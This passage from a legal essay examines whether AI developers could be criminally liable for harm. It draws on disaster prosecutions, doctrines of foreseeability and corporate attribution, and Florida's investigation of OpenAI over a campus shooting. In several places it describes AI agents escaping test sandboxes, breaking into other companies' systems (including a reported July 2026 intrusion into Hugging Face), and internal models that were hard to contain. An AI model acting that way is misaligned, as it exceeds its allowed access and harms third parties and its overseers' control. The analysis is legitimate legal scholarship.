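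The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittals of the other two. It accepted that the 2002 assessment had not shown a "realistic possibility" of a wave above ten metres. The assessment's publisher had rated its reliability low, and regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it. The prosecution did not argue that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time, so its case depended on a duty to shut the plant down. The lower court had held that such a drastic step, by a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, required a strong warning.

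Maeda (2025), a professor of criminal law, considers this the expected result under Japanese case law in the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, since courts there take into account the value of the defendant's activity. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, objects that the executives had delayed measures their own employees requested.

The ruling resembles the Hand formula, in that a more expensive precaution needs a greater danger to justify it. An AI developer could gain little by arguing that a precaution was too expensive, because postponing one test usually costs far less than switching off a power station. A less certain warning should therefore be enough to justify the delay.

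One of the judges, Koichi Kusano, agreed with the acquittal but suggested that prosecutors might instead have charged the failure to report the estimate. Reporting would have cost TEPCO almost nothing. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until it met any new requirement, so a prompt report in 2008 might have left all the threatened reactors idle when the wave came. The argument is weakest on causation, because the government would have had to act on an assessment that it had not fully accepted, and Kusano himself conceded that this needed careful study.

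A lawsuit by shareholders also failed in the end. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, after finding that the company could have made the buildings watertight in time. The Tokyo High Court reversed that award in June 2025, again because the tsunami was not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

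### A fire in a university laboratory

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a plastic syringe to draw up a chemical that catches fire in air. The plunger came out and the liquid ignited. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, was not in the room. But two months earlier the university's inspectors had found people in his group working without lab coats, and state investigators found no record that anyone had trained Sangji to handle the chemical. Harran said she was an experienced chemist.

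In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with causing a death by wilfully violating workplace safety standards. It was probably the first American felony case against a professor over a laboratory accident. The charge can be a felony in California, and it applies to anyone who directs other employees' work. "Wilfully" means that the defendant chose to act or not to act, even without wishing to hurt anyone or break the law.

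The prosecution could therefore rely on written rules about protective clothing and training. Lax safety habits were common in university chemistry at the time, so on a manslaughter charge the defence could have argued that Harran was no more careless than his peers. That argument helps little against a charge of breaking a specific rule.

Neither case reached a verdict. In 2012 the university accepted responsibility, agreed to new safety measures and funded a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, and prosecutors dropped the charges against it. In 2014 Harran made a deal similar to a deferred prosecution agreement. He paid $10,000 to a burn centre and promised 800 hours of community service, and a judge dismissed the charges against him in 2018. Harran kept his job, and Sangji's family thought the deal far too lenient.

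### The Verrückt water slide

Kansas prosecutors had no binding technical rules to rely on when they tried to punish the designers of Verrückt (German for "insane"), a 17-storey water slide. Jeffrey Henry, a co-owner of the Schlitterbahn water parks, came up with the idea in 2012 to impress the producers of a television series. He designed the slide with John Schooley, and it opened in Kansas City in 2014. On 7 August 2016, a raft left the slide and struck the metal structure above it, killing ten-year-old Caleb Schwab and injuring the two women riding with him.

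A grand jury indicted Henry and Schooley for second-degree murder in 2018, and Tyler Miles, the park's operations manager, for involuntary manslaughter. According to the indictment, neither designer had relevant engineering credentials, and Insurance Journal reports that the indictment described no engineer as directly involved in engineering the slide. Rafts had gone airborne before, even with Henry and Schooley aboard, and GBH (2018) reports 13 alleged earlier injuries. Miles had the power to close the ride but kept it open, and St. Louis Public Radio's *Inside Schlitterbahn Indictment* (2018) reports that he allegedly received 21 written reports that the brakes needed maintenance.

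Those allegations would have made a strong case for recklessness. No jury ever decided whether they were true, because Judge Robert Burns dismissed the charges in February 2019. KMUW's *Judge Throws Out Criminal Charges Stemming From Death On Schlitterbahn Water Slide* (2019) lists three reasons:

- The prosecutors had shown the grand jury a dramatised television programme about the slide.
- Their expert had told it about a death at another Schlitterbahn park.
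- The expert had also referred repeatedly to engineering standards that Kansas law did not require when the slide was built.

Some of the most damaging quotations came from the programme. Schooley, for example, said that if the builders really knew how to do this, "it wouldn't be that spectacular". The company said that such scenes were acted.

The ruling on standards should worry anyone who expects voluntary AI guidelines to support a prosecution, but it is narrow. A trial jury can usually hear about voluntary standards as evidence of what careful people do, as long as nobody presents them as law. Burns also left prosecutors free to bring the case again, but they do not appear to have done so. The Schwab family settled its civil claim for about $20 million.

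### The Titan submersible

The warnings were clearest in the case of the *Titan* submersible. Stockton Rush, who ignored them, was the chief executive of OceanGate, a company in Washington State that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Most deep-diving submersibles have metal hulls, but OceanGate built *Titan*'s from carbon fibre, glued to titanium at each end. No country or recognised body had registered, certified or inspected it. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of more than 3,300 metres, killing Rush and the four people with him.

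OceanGate's director of marine operations criticised the vessel in 2018. The company fired him, and he complained to the federal workplace regulator, which did not investigate in time. In March that year, members of the Marine Technology Society, an industry body, wrote to Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. The first hull was damaged in test dives, and senior staff persuaded Rush to stop diving and replace it. By 2023 those staff had left, and the company had no engineering director.

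Rush told people that the hull's sensors would give ample warning. If the hull fell quiet and then began to make noises again, that would be a sign of danger. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that this had happened between the 2021 and 2022 expeditions. After dive 80, in 2022, strain measurements also showed that the hull was behaving differently. OceanGate had the data but plotted it in a way that hid the change, then stored the vessel outdoors for most of a Canadian winter. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticises the company's engineering and its analysis of the sensor data.

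The Coast Guard board concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to four deaths, but it did not find him guilty of a crime. If he had survived, the board would have recommended sending the case to the Department of Justice to consider a criminal investigation under the seaman's manslaughter statute.

The statute is unusually strict because negligence is enough to convict a ship's officers, though a company's managers must have acted "knowingly and willfully" (Hilder and Creech, *Seaman's Manslaughter*, 2019). Rush was both the pilot and the chief executive, so prosecutors could have used the lower standard for what he did as pilot. MarineLink describes the leading case, in which a tugboat pilot impaired by cocaine caused a fatal sinking, and a federal appeals court rejected the pilot's argument that the prosecution had to prove gross negligence.

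Some judges are less willing to imprison people for ordinary carelessness. In 2022 a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a charge against the captain of the *Conception*, a dive boat on which 34 people had died in a fire, because the indictment did not allege gross negligence. Prosecutors rewrote the indictment, and a jury convicted him.

Prosecutors could probably have proved gross negligence against Rush as well. Recklessness would have been harder to prove, because a man who rides in his own submersible presumably believes it will hold, as his lawyers would have stressed. But even a sincere belief can be unreasonable, and by Rush's own test the hull was no longer safe.

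The passengers had signed waivers, and OceanGate called them "mission specialists". But Rush had falsely claimed large safety margins and exaggerated how many test dives the final hull had made, so the passengers could hardly have accepted the actual risk.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways hung one above the other fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway's connections carried only that walkway's weight. The steel company proposed using two shorter sets of rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and held on to the other's legs instead.

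Jack Gillum's engineering firm approved the change. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, assured the architects that it was sound, but nobody at the firm had calculated whether the connection could carry the load. Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load the building code required. Part of the lobby's roof had collapsed during construction in 1979, which gave the engineers a good reason to check everything again.

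Federal and county prosecutors investigated the collapse and announced in 1983 that they had found no evidence of a crime. Recklessness would have been hard to prove, since an engineer who never does the calculation doesn't know that the connection will fail. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's engineering licences in 1986.

### Comparing the six cases

The table leaves out the outcomes and sets out the facts a court would weigh. For Verrückt, they are mostly allegations.

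| Case | Warning | Control | Competence | Accepted practice | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Limits on power and rods, but no word of the rods' flaw | Dyatlov ran the test; others designed the reactor | Experienced nuclear engineer | Broke the test plan and the rod limit | Staff, firefighters and the region |
| Fukushima | Estimate of a 15.7-metre wave, on a disputed basis | Executives could order defences or a shutdown | Specialists advised them | Others had not fully adopted the assessment | Workers, patients and residents |
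| UCLA | Inspectors reported missing lab coats | Harran ran the laboratory | Expert professor, junior assistant | Allegedly broke written safety rules | An employee |
| Verrückt | Earlier injuries and 21 brake reports | Designers and the operations manager | No relevant credentials | Ignored voluntary standards | Paying visitors, including children |
| Titan | Staff, outside experts and the hull's own data | Rush, almost alone | Too little expertise in carbon-fibre hulls | No certification or outside inspection | Four people besides Rush |
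| Hyatt Regency | A question about the change; an earlier roof collapse | Engineers who approved the drawings | Qualified and licensed | Skipped a basic calculation | Hotel guests |

A warning helps the prosecution most if it concerns the danger that killed people and comes from a source the defendant trusted. Rush had chosen the hull's sensors as his safeguard, so he could not easily dismiss what they recorded. Muto and Takekuro, by contrast, could say that experts disagreed about the warning they had received.

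Control matters for a similar reason. Dyatlov could have stopped the test but could not have redesigned the rods. The safety driver in Uber's crash was in a similar position. The director in the laboratory example would not have that excuse if she had designed the test, approved the sandbox and ordered the run herself.

Both expertise and the lack of it can count against a defendant. The Coast Guard argued that Rush's training gave him the knowledge to understand the risks. The indictment of Henry and Schooley alleged that they lacked the expertise to design such a slide. German lawyers call this fault *Übernahmeverschulden*, taking on a task one is not equipped to do. The term would fit a developer that gives an agent hacking tools when nobody on its staff knows how to secure a network.

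These cases offer little evidence that courts punish people most readily for endangering outsiders who had no say in the risk. The Fukushima patients had no say, yet the executives were acquitted, while Harran faced felony charges over the death of one employee. Exposing outsiders to a risk makes it harder to justify, but it does not help prove that the defendant should have foreseen the danger.

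The wording of the offence probably explains more. Dyatlov and Harran faced charges of breaking safety rules, and Rush might have faced a charge that requires only negligence. In the two Kansas City cases, prosecutors had to rely on general criminal law. Six cases are too few to prove this explanation, and the wording doesn't always decide the outcome. In the Fukushima case, even Japan's low standard of fault did not lead to convictions, because the judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen the tsunami.

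### What a licence adds

The Hyatt engineers lost their licences for conduct that prosecutors had not considered criminal. The commission that heard the case defined gross negligence as conduct showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The duty was to check the connection, so an engineer who knew he had not checked it could be guilty even if it had never occurred to him that the walkway might fall. A criminal court would have asked about the danger to people and required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

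Licensing also establishes who is responsible. Gillum had put his professional seal on the drawings, which made him responsible for them under Missouri law even though he had left the details to Duncan. In a large organisation, where everybody can say that somebody else approved a decision, a seal identifies one responsible person before anything goes wrong. It also gives that person a reason to refuse an employer's instruction, because she could lose her licence. A licensing board can also act before anyone is hurt.

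But the threat of losing a licence deters only people who care about keeping it. Rush held a Coast Guard credential for small vessels on inland waters. According to the Coast Guard, he obtained it with a fraudulent letter about his experience and piloted *Titan* in the open Atlantic, where the credential was not valid. The board would have sought to revoke it if he had lived.

AI engineers generally have no licence to lose. An American can train a frontier model or design a test of a hacking agent without passing any professional examination. The national body that sets engineering examinations offered one in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing, so many of the people who design cars and aircraft have no licence either. Unless lawmakers narrowed that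 exemption, a licensing requirement for AI engineers would not cover most staff at the large developers.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, considers what would change if courts treated AI engineers as professionals. An ordinary defendant can be negligent even when following industry custom, but doctors and lawyers need only meet the customary standards of their profession. Where competent practitioners disagree, they may follow a recognised minority. Choi thinks this approach may suit AI, where methods change quickly and experts disagree. As professionals, AI engineers would also need malpractice insurance, which nobody yet sells to them. Choi does not think professionals must have a licence, but accepts that licensing effectively keeps unqualified people out.

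The customary standard is risky in a young industry because if most laboratories run their agents in leaky sandboxes, leaky sandboxes meet the standard. Choi answers that courts could still punish practices that anyone can see are unacceptable, and he suggests that experts list the worst ones, as they have begun to do in cybersecurity. Such a list would be much easier to write than a licensing examination, and it would help a prosecutor explain to a jury what the director should have known.

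## Can a developer be guilty of harm it did not foresee?

The Fukushima executives were acquitted because the judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen the tsunami. AI developers can make a similar argument, since their systems regularly surprise them. A developer can also argue that it did not know of the danger, that nobody senior enough was at fault, or that the harm was a user's own crime. The last argument is the hardest to answer, and it is a serious obstacle to Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting.

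### Predicting the kind of harm

Programmers wrote the rules that older software followed, so they could in principle work out what it would do. Modern AI models learn from examples, which makes them much harder to predict. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the example of a pet robot that learns from experience that galloping uses less battery power, and then gallops into a child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, so on one view nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Criminal lawyers also use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which asking the usual questions about foreseeability and awareness does not identify anyone at fault.

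The robot's maker has a weaker defence than this suggests. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, and the exact way it happened matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The workers could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp but could not have expected an explosion, and the House of Lords held that this difference did not matter. *Hughes* was a civil claim, but the Model Penal Code's rule that the result must be within the risk works in much the same way.

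Deciding how broadly to describe the harm is harder. Foreseeing that a machine might somehow go wrong is not enough for a crime, because that is true of every machine. But if the prosecution had to show that the director in the laboratory example could have predicted which flaw her agent would find and which hospital it would reach, hardly anyone could be convicted. A sensible approach is to ask what the missing precaution would have prevented. Closing the internet connection would have stopped the agent whichever route it took, so the director's inability to predict the route should not excuse her. The prosecution would still have to show that the agent endangered lives, since damage to files alone would not be enough.

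A developer's argument that it couldn't predict what its system would do can also count against it. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) compares this argument to the excuse of a zoo manager who lets a tiger into the street and then pleads that nobody can control a tiger. A developer that knows its system may act in dangerous and unexpected ways can foresee that it may cause harm. Taken literally, this reasoning would make anyone who put a learning machine on the road negligent whenever it hurt somebody. The paper therefore suggests limiting criminal liability to people who failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk. That limit seems right, because a developer that can't predict what an agent will do has a reason to build a stronger sandbox, and a court can judge whether it did.

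In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider harm that nobody can trace to a culpable person. One of their examples is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that an art group gave about $100 in bitcoin each week to buy random items from an illegal online market. It bought some ecstasy pills, which the artists exhibited in a Swiss gallery. The police seized the exhibits in January 2015, but prosecutors decided not to charge the artists. Foreseeability is easy to establish in this case. The artists never knew what the program would buy next, but they had good reason to expect that it might buy illegal drugs.

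Other cases are more difficult because investigators may be unable to find the person responsible, dozens of people may have made mistakes too small to deserve punishment, or no one may have been at fault. Abbott and Sarch discuss punishing the AI system itself but conclude that more modest changes to the law would be better. If no one was at fault, acquittal is the correct result, and the victims need compensation. Many small mistakes are a bigger problem for prosecutors, because together they may mean the company was very badly run.

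What a reasonable developer can foresee also changes as the industry gains experience. A few years ago, a laboratory could have said that no AI agent had ever broken out of a test and into another company's computers. That has not been true since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Not knowing, and not wanting to know

English law is surprisingly lenient towards a developer who never ran the only test that would have revealed a danger. In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist in Ipswich, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test. Photographs of his eyes showed swollen optic nerves, a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Rose missed this because she did not properly carry out the legally required examination of the backs of his eyes. Vincent died that July, and in 2016 a jury convicted her of gross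 negligence manslaughter.

The Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction in *R v Rose* (2017) because nothing Rose knew at the time indicated a risk of death. It held that the risk must be serious and obvious from what the defendant knew, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. The judges feared that otherwise any professional who skipped a routine test could be guilty of manslaughter if the test would have revealed a fatal illness.

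Rose escaped conviction because she had not looked, which is an uncomfortable result. The jury in *Misra* convicted junior doctors who had their patient's pulse and temperature in front of them and failed to understand what they meant. Still, the judges had a point about routine tests, which very rarely reveal anything fatal.

*Rose* would help an English director who had not read her logs, because the prosecution could not rely on what they contained. It would have to show that the facts she knew, such as her agent's skill at breaking into computers and the lack of any check on the connection, made a risk of death obvious. A jury might think that those facts made only a risk of data theft obvious. An American court might reason similarly, because the Model Penal Code judges a defendant's failure to perceive the risk in light of the circumstances known to her.

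A defendant who deliberately avoids the truth gets no such protection. Just Security notes that prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state through wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied another firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. This was a patent case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law.

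Prosecutors will seldom need to prove that a developer was wilfully blind, because wilful blindness matters mainly for crimes that require knowledge. Recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and a manager who cancels a test for fear of the result may well be aware of one. An email telling staff not to test something before the launch could therefore hurt a developer's defence as much as a bad test result.

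The table assumes that someone has died and that the conduct and the risk were serious enough to meet the rest of each definition.

| What the developer did | Under the Model Penal Code | In England |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, understood the danger and went ahead | Reckless | Gross negligence manslaughter |
| Suspected the danger and avoided the test | Reckless | Gross negligence manslaughter is likely, because the suspicion is part of what it knew |
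| Skipped the test without suspecting anything, although the facts it knew made the danger obvious | Criminally negligent | Gross negligence manslaughter |
| Skipped the test, and nothing else it knew made the danger obvious | Civil negligence; criminal negligence is arguable | Civil negligence only, under *Rose* |

A developer therefore gains by not testing only if nothing it already knows suggests the danger. That is unlikely for a company that trains an agent to attack computer networks, but more plausible for the maker of an ordinary chatbot with an ability that nobody suspected. A developer that skips testing also gives up its best evidence that it took care. If regulations require the test, as the European Union's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models, skipping it breaks those rules whatever the model later does.

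The same incentive affects the monitoring of customers. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, warns that a legal duty to act on threatening conversations could lead AI companies to monitor fewer of them, to avoid acquiring the knowledge that triggers the duty. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after an AI system had flagged a user and human staff had reviewed the case. That limits the burden on companies, but they could still avoid the duty by reviewing nothing, so the law would first have to require them to monitor.

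### When the company is guilty

A developer is a company, so it can know or intend things only through its people. Countries differ a great deal in their rules of corporate attribution, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's.

American federal law is the harshest on companies. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been criminally liable for any crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. The hotel's manager had told him not to take part in the boycott, but the appeal court upheld the company's conviction.

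Federal courts have also combined what different employees knew. The Bank of New England had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer repeatedly avoided these reports by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, and in 1987 an appeal court approved that instruction. A court could similarly combine an engineer's knowledge that an AI laboratory's sandbox had a hole with a researcher's knowledge that the agent could get through it. Courts are more reluctant to find a guilty intention by adding together what several innocent employees thought. The same objection applies to recklessness, because it is artificial to say a company was aware of a danger to people that neither employee recognised.

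Homicide is mostly a matter of state law, and many states follow the Model Penal Code. For most serious offences, the Code allows a company to be convicted only if its board or a senior manager was involved. Arizona's version of that rule made it harder to prosecute Uber.

English law used to be stricter still about whose fault counted. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found the ferry's operator careless at every level, but the company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove the crime against anyone senior enough to represent the company. The judge would not let them combine several people's failings to prove the company's guilt.

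Parliament has relaxed this in two ways. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, as long as senior management played a substantial part. No individual has to be guilty. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, that a senior manager commits within the scope of his or her authority. The Crime and Policing legislation introduced in 2025 extends this rule to all offences. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, which would probably include the head of a large developer's research or safety division.

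The senior-manager rule still requires one guilty person. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer system and records are lost but nobody dies, the 2007 Act does not apply, and the prosecution has to find a senior manager who personally committed an offence. The laboratory would probably escape conviction if ten managers had each been slightly careless.

Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, would instead treat some AI systems as employees for the purposes of liability. Companies are replacing employees with software, and when the software does something that would be a crime if an employee did it, there may be no guilty employee through whom to hold the company liable. Under the proposal, a company "employs" a system if it has substantial control over the system and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the system's conduct as it would be for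 a human employee's.

The proposal fits the escaped agent rather well. If a human security tester at the laboratory had broken into the hospital to finish an assignment, American law could hold the laboratory responsible even if it had forbidden the break-in, as the Hilton case shows. It seems odd for the laboratory to be better off because it gave the assignment to a machine. The main difficulty is mens rea, because unauthorised access is a crime only if the intruder knows or intends certain things, and lawyers disagree about whether software can know anything. A court could look at how the system behaved and at the reasoning it wrote down. An agent that wrote that it was inside a hospital's network and carried on would satisfy some practical test of knowledge, even if it had no conscious experience.

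A more serious objection is that Diamantis's model would convict careful companies. A human employee who commits a crime for the firm is at least personally to blame. If the agent is a machine and the laboratory took every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame, and convicting the laboratory amounts to strict liability. The model is therefore more attractive for compensation and regulatory fines than for manslaughter. No American court appears to have adopted it for criminal cases.

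### What warnings prove

The leaders of AI companies have warned the public about their own products for years. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An American prosecutor could read that statement to a jury, because the rules of evidence generally allow a party's own words to be used against it. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, made a similar argument in a civil case when he asked for an injunction in September, saying that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

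Such warnings are weak evidence in a criminal case, because the prosecution has to show that the defendant was aware of the particular risk that the charge concerns. A chief executive can fear that some future system may escape human control without recognising that this year's chatbot might help a gunman choose his ammunition.

Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. This difficulty is close to the danger a prosecutor would have to prove after an escape. If one of those models later got out and killed someone, its developer could not easily claim that nobody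 had considered the possibility.

The report would still be only a starting point, because an unnamed source in the press can't be cross-examined. A jury would need to hear from the employees or see what they wrote. The staff also disagree about whether the problems are fixable or training should stop, and that kind of disagreement among experts helped the Fukushima executives. Most of the reported doubts are about releasing the models. Keeping a model inside the company responds to those doubts but doesn't make an internal test safer, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

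It also matters who at the company had the doubts. An American federal court might treat an engineer's doubts as the company's knowledge. In England they would count for much less unless they reached a senior manager, so a prosecutor would look for a message showing that they had.

Prosecutors therefore want internal documents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a clear case would probably involve documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. Tokson thought a conviction without them was possible in theory but difficult in practice (*Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?*, The Star, 2026). Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, suggest that the evidence would resemble that in a recent civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable for harm to children on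 its platforms. Meta had received repeated warnings from inside and outside the company about specific failures in its child-safety systems, but kept the design choices that caused the harm. The strongest document in an AI case would be equally specific, such as a report that the same agent had already escaped from the same sandbox.

### When a user commits the crime

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. In the hours and minutes beforehand, Ikner asked it when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Investigators say ChatGPT also answered questions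 about guns and ammunition.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* bases the investigation on the state's law of accomplices, under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. His office demanded two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for charts of the company's executives and senior managers on three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Such records would help identify a person whose knowledge could count as the company's.

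OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The company says it gave the police information about the suspect's account after the shooting and continues to cooperate.

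The accomplice theory has a serious weakness, because helping a criminal is not enough to make someone an accomplice. In Florida, an accomplice must consciously intend the crime to be committed. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) illustrates the same rule in California with *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He treated them like his other customers and charged them nothing extra, so the court held that he had no stake in their crimes and was not their accomplice. Sheppard expects AI developers to have a similar defence, even if occasional tragedies are foreseeable.

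Two federal prosecutions that Just Security describes show that it matters whether a company gave wrongdoers special help or the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer. In the other case, a jury convicted three officers of Backpage, a website full of advertisements for prostitution. Its staff had edited the advertisements to conceal what was for sale and coached customers on getting past its own moderators. OpenAI looks more like FedEx because ChatGPT is a general service, but the chatbot wrote a separate answer to each of Ikner's questions, which is more specific than anything FedEx did for a pharmacy.

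Imagining ChatGPT as a person doesn't help much either. Sheppard thinks that Ikner had made his intentions clear and that a human adviser would have been an accomplice. Even if that is right, the adviser would be guilty because of what he understood and wanted. ChatGPT may have had the relevant messages, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read them before the shooting, let alone wanted the attack to succeed. Diamantis's approach could make the chatbot's answers the company's own, but a prosecutor would still need to prove intent.

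Prosecutors could avoid having to prove intent by charging recklessness or negligence, which the lawyers AFP consulted thought were the most plausible charges. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", a standard close to recklessness. Prosecutors would then have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths. An accomplice charge does not strictly require this, because an accomplice is guilty even if the killer would have managed without help. On a manslaughter charge, OpenAI could argue that Ikner would have found the same facts with a search engine and carried out the attack anyway.

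It could also argue that the gunman's own decision broke the chain of causation. English courts firmly accept this kind of argument. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had made a free and informed choice. Under New Jersey's criminal code, juries must similarly consider whether the result depended too much on another person's decision.

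Other American courts give more weight to whether the later crime was foreseeable. In November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot dead four students at his school in Oxford, Michigan, with a gun his father had bought him four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, school staff showed both parents a violent drawing he had made, but the parents left him at school and did not mention the gun. They later argued that only their son had caused the deaths. An appeal court let the case go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was foreseeable, and in 2024 juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter.

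The Crumbleys were warned about their son on the morning of the shooting. OpenAI could foresee that someone among its hundreds of millions of users would one day plan a murder, but every telephone company can foresee the same about its customers. Uthmeier would have a much stronger case if he could show from the company's records that its staff knew ChatGPT kept helping people who sounded like killers and did not change it. That would be a known defect in the product, and the prosecution would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Ikner.

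In a nearly opposite case, OpenAI had a warning about a particular person, as the Crumbleys did, and the complaint is that it kept silent. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT months earlier over violent conversations, but she had opened another account. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it.

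Silence is normally a crime only if the law imposes a duty to speak or act. Parents have such a duty to control their children, but it is unclear whether a chatbot company has one towards strangers. The nearest precedent is a civil case that Lior describes. In 1969 a patient told his therapist at the University of California that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person from a dangerous patient. Extending that duty to AI companies would be a large step even in a civil court, because AI companies have far more users than a therapist has patients and often don't know who is in danger. Ramsden and Loring add that courts have been wary of duties that would require companies to watch everything their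 users say.

OpenAI is already making these arguments in the civil cases over the Florida shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also argues ChatGPT is not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply. A civil ruling that OpenAI had no duty would make a prosecution for negligence very difficult. If OpenAI lost, the ruling would help prosecutors less, because they would still need to prove gross fault beyond reasonable doubt.

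Uthmeier's office has extended the criminal investigation to the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. On 1 June 2026 Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The injunction request is part of that suit, as Rohrer (2026) explains in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The criminal investigation was still open on 8 September, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), and the office does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees. On the same day Uthmeier called for a new law to punish companies whose AI systems take part in crimes, which suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough. WTXL reports that Ikner's trial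 is due to begin on 8 June 2027.

A developer whose agent escapes from a test can't rely on most of these arguments about causation. No human criminal comes between the laboratory and the patient, and the law does not treat a machine's choice as the free decision of a responsible person. The agent's conduct is closer to the escaped tiger's. The hospital may have been careless about security, but another party's ordinary carelessness seldom breaks the chain of causation, especially if the agent's purpose was to find and exploit such carelessness.

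## Was OpenAI's July 2026 security test a crime?

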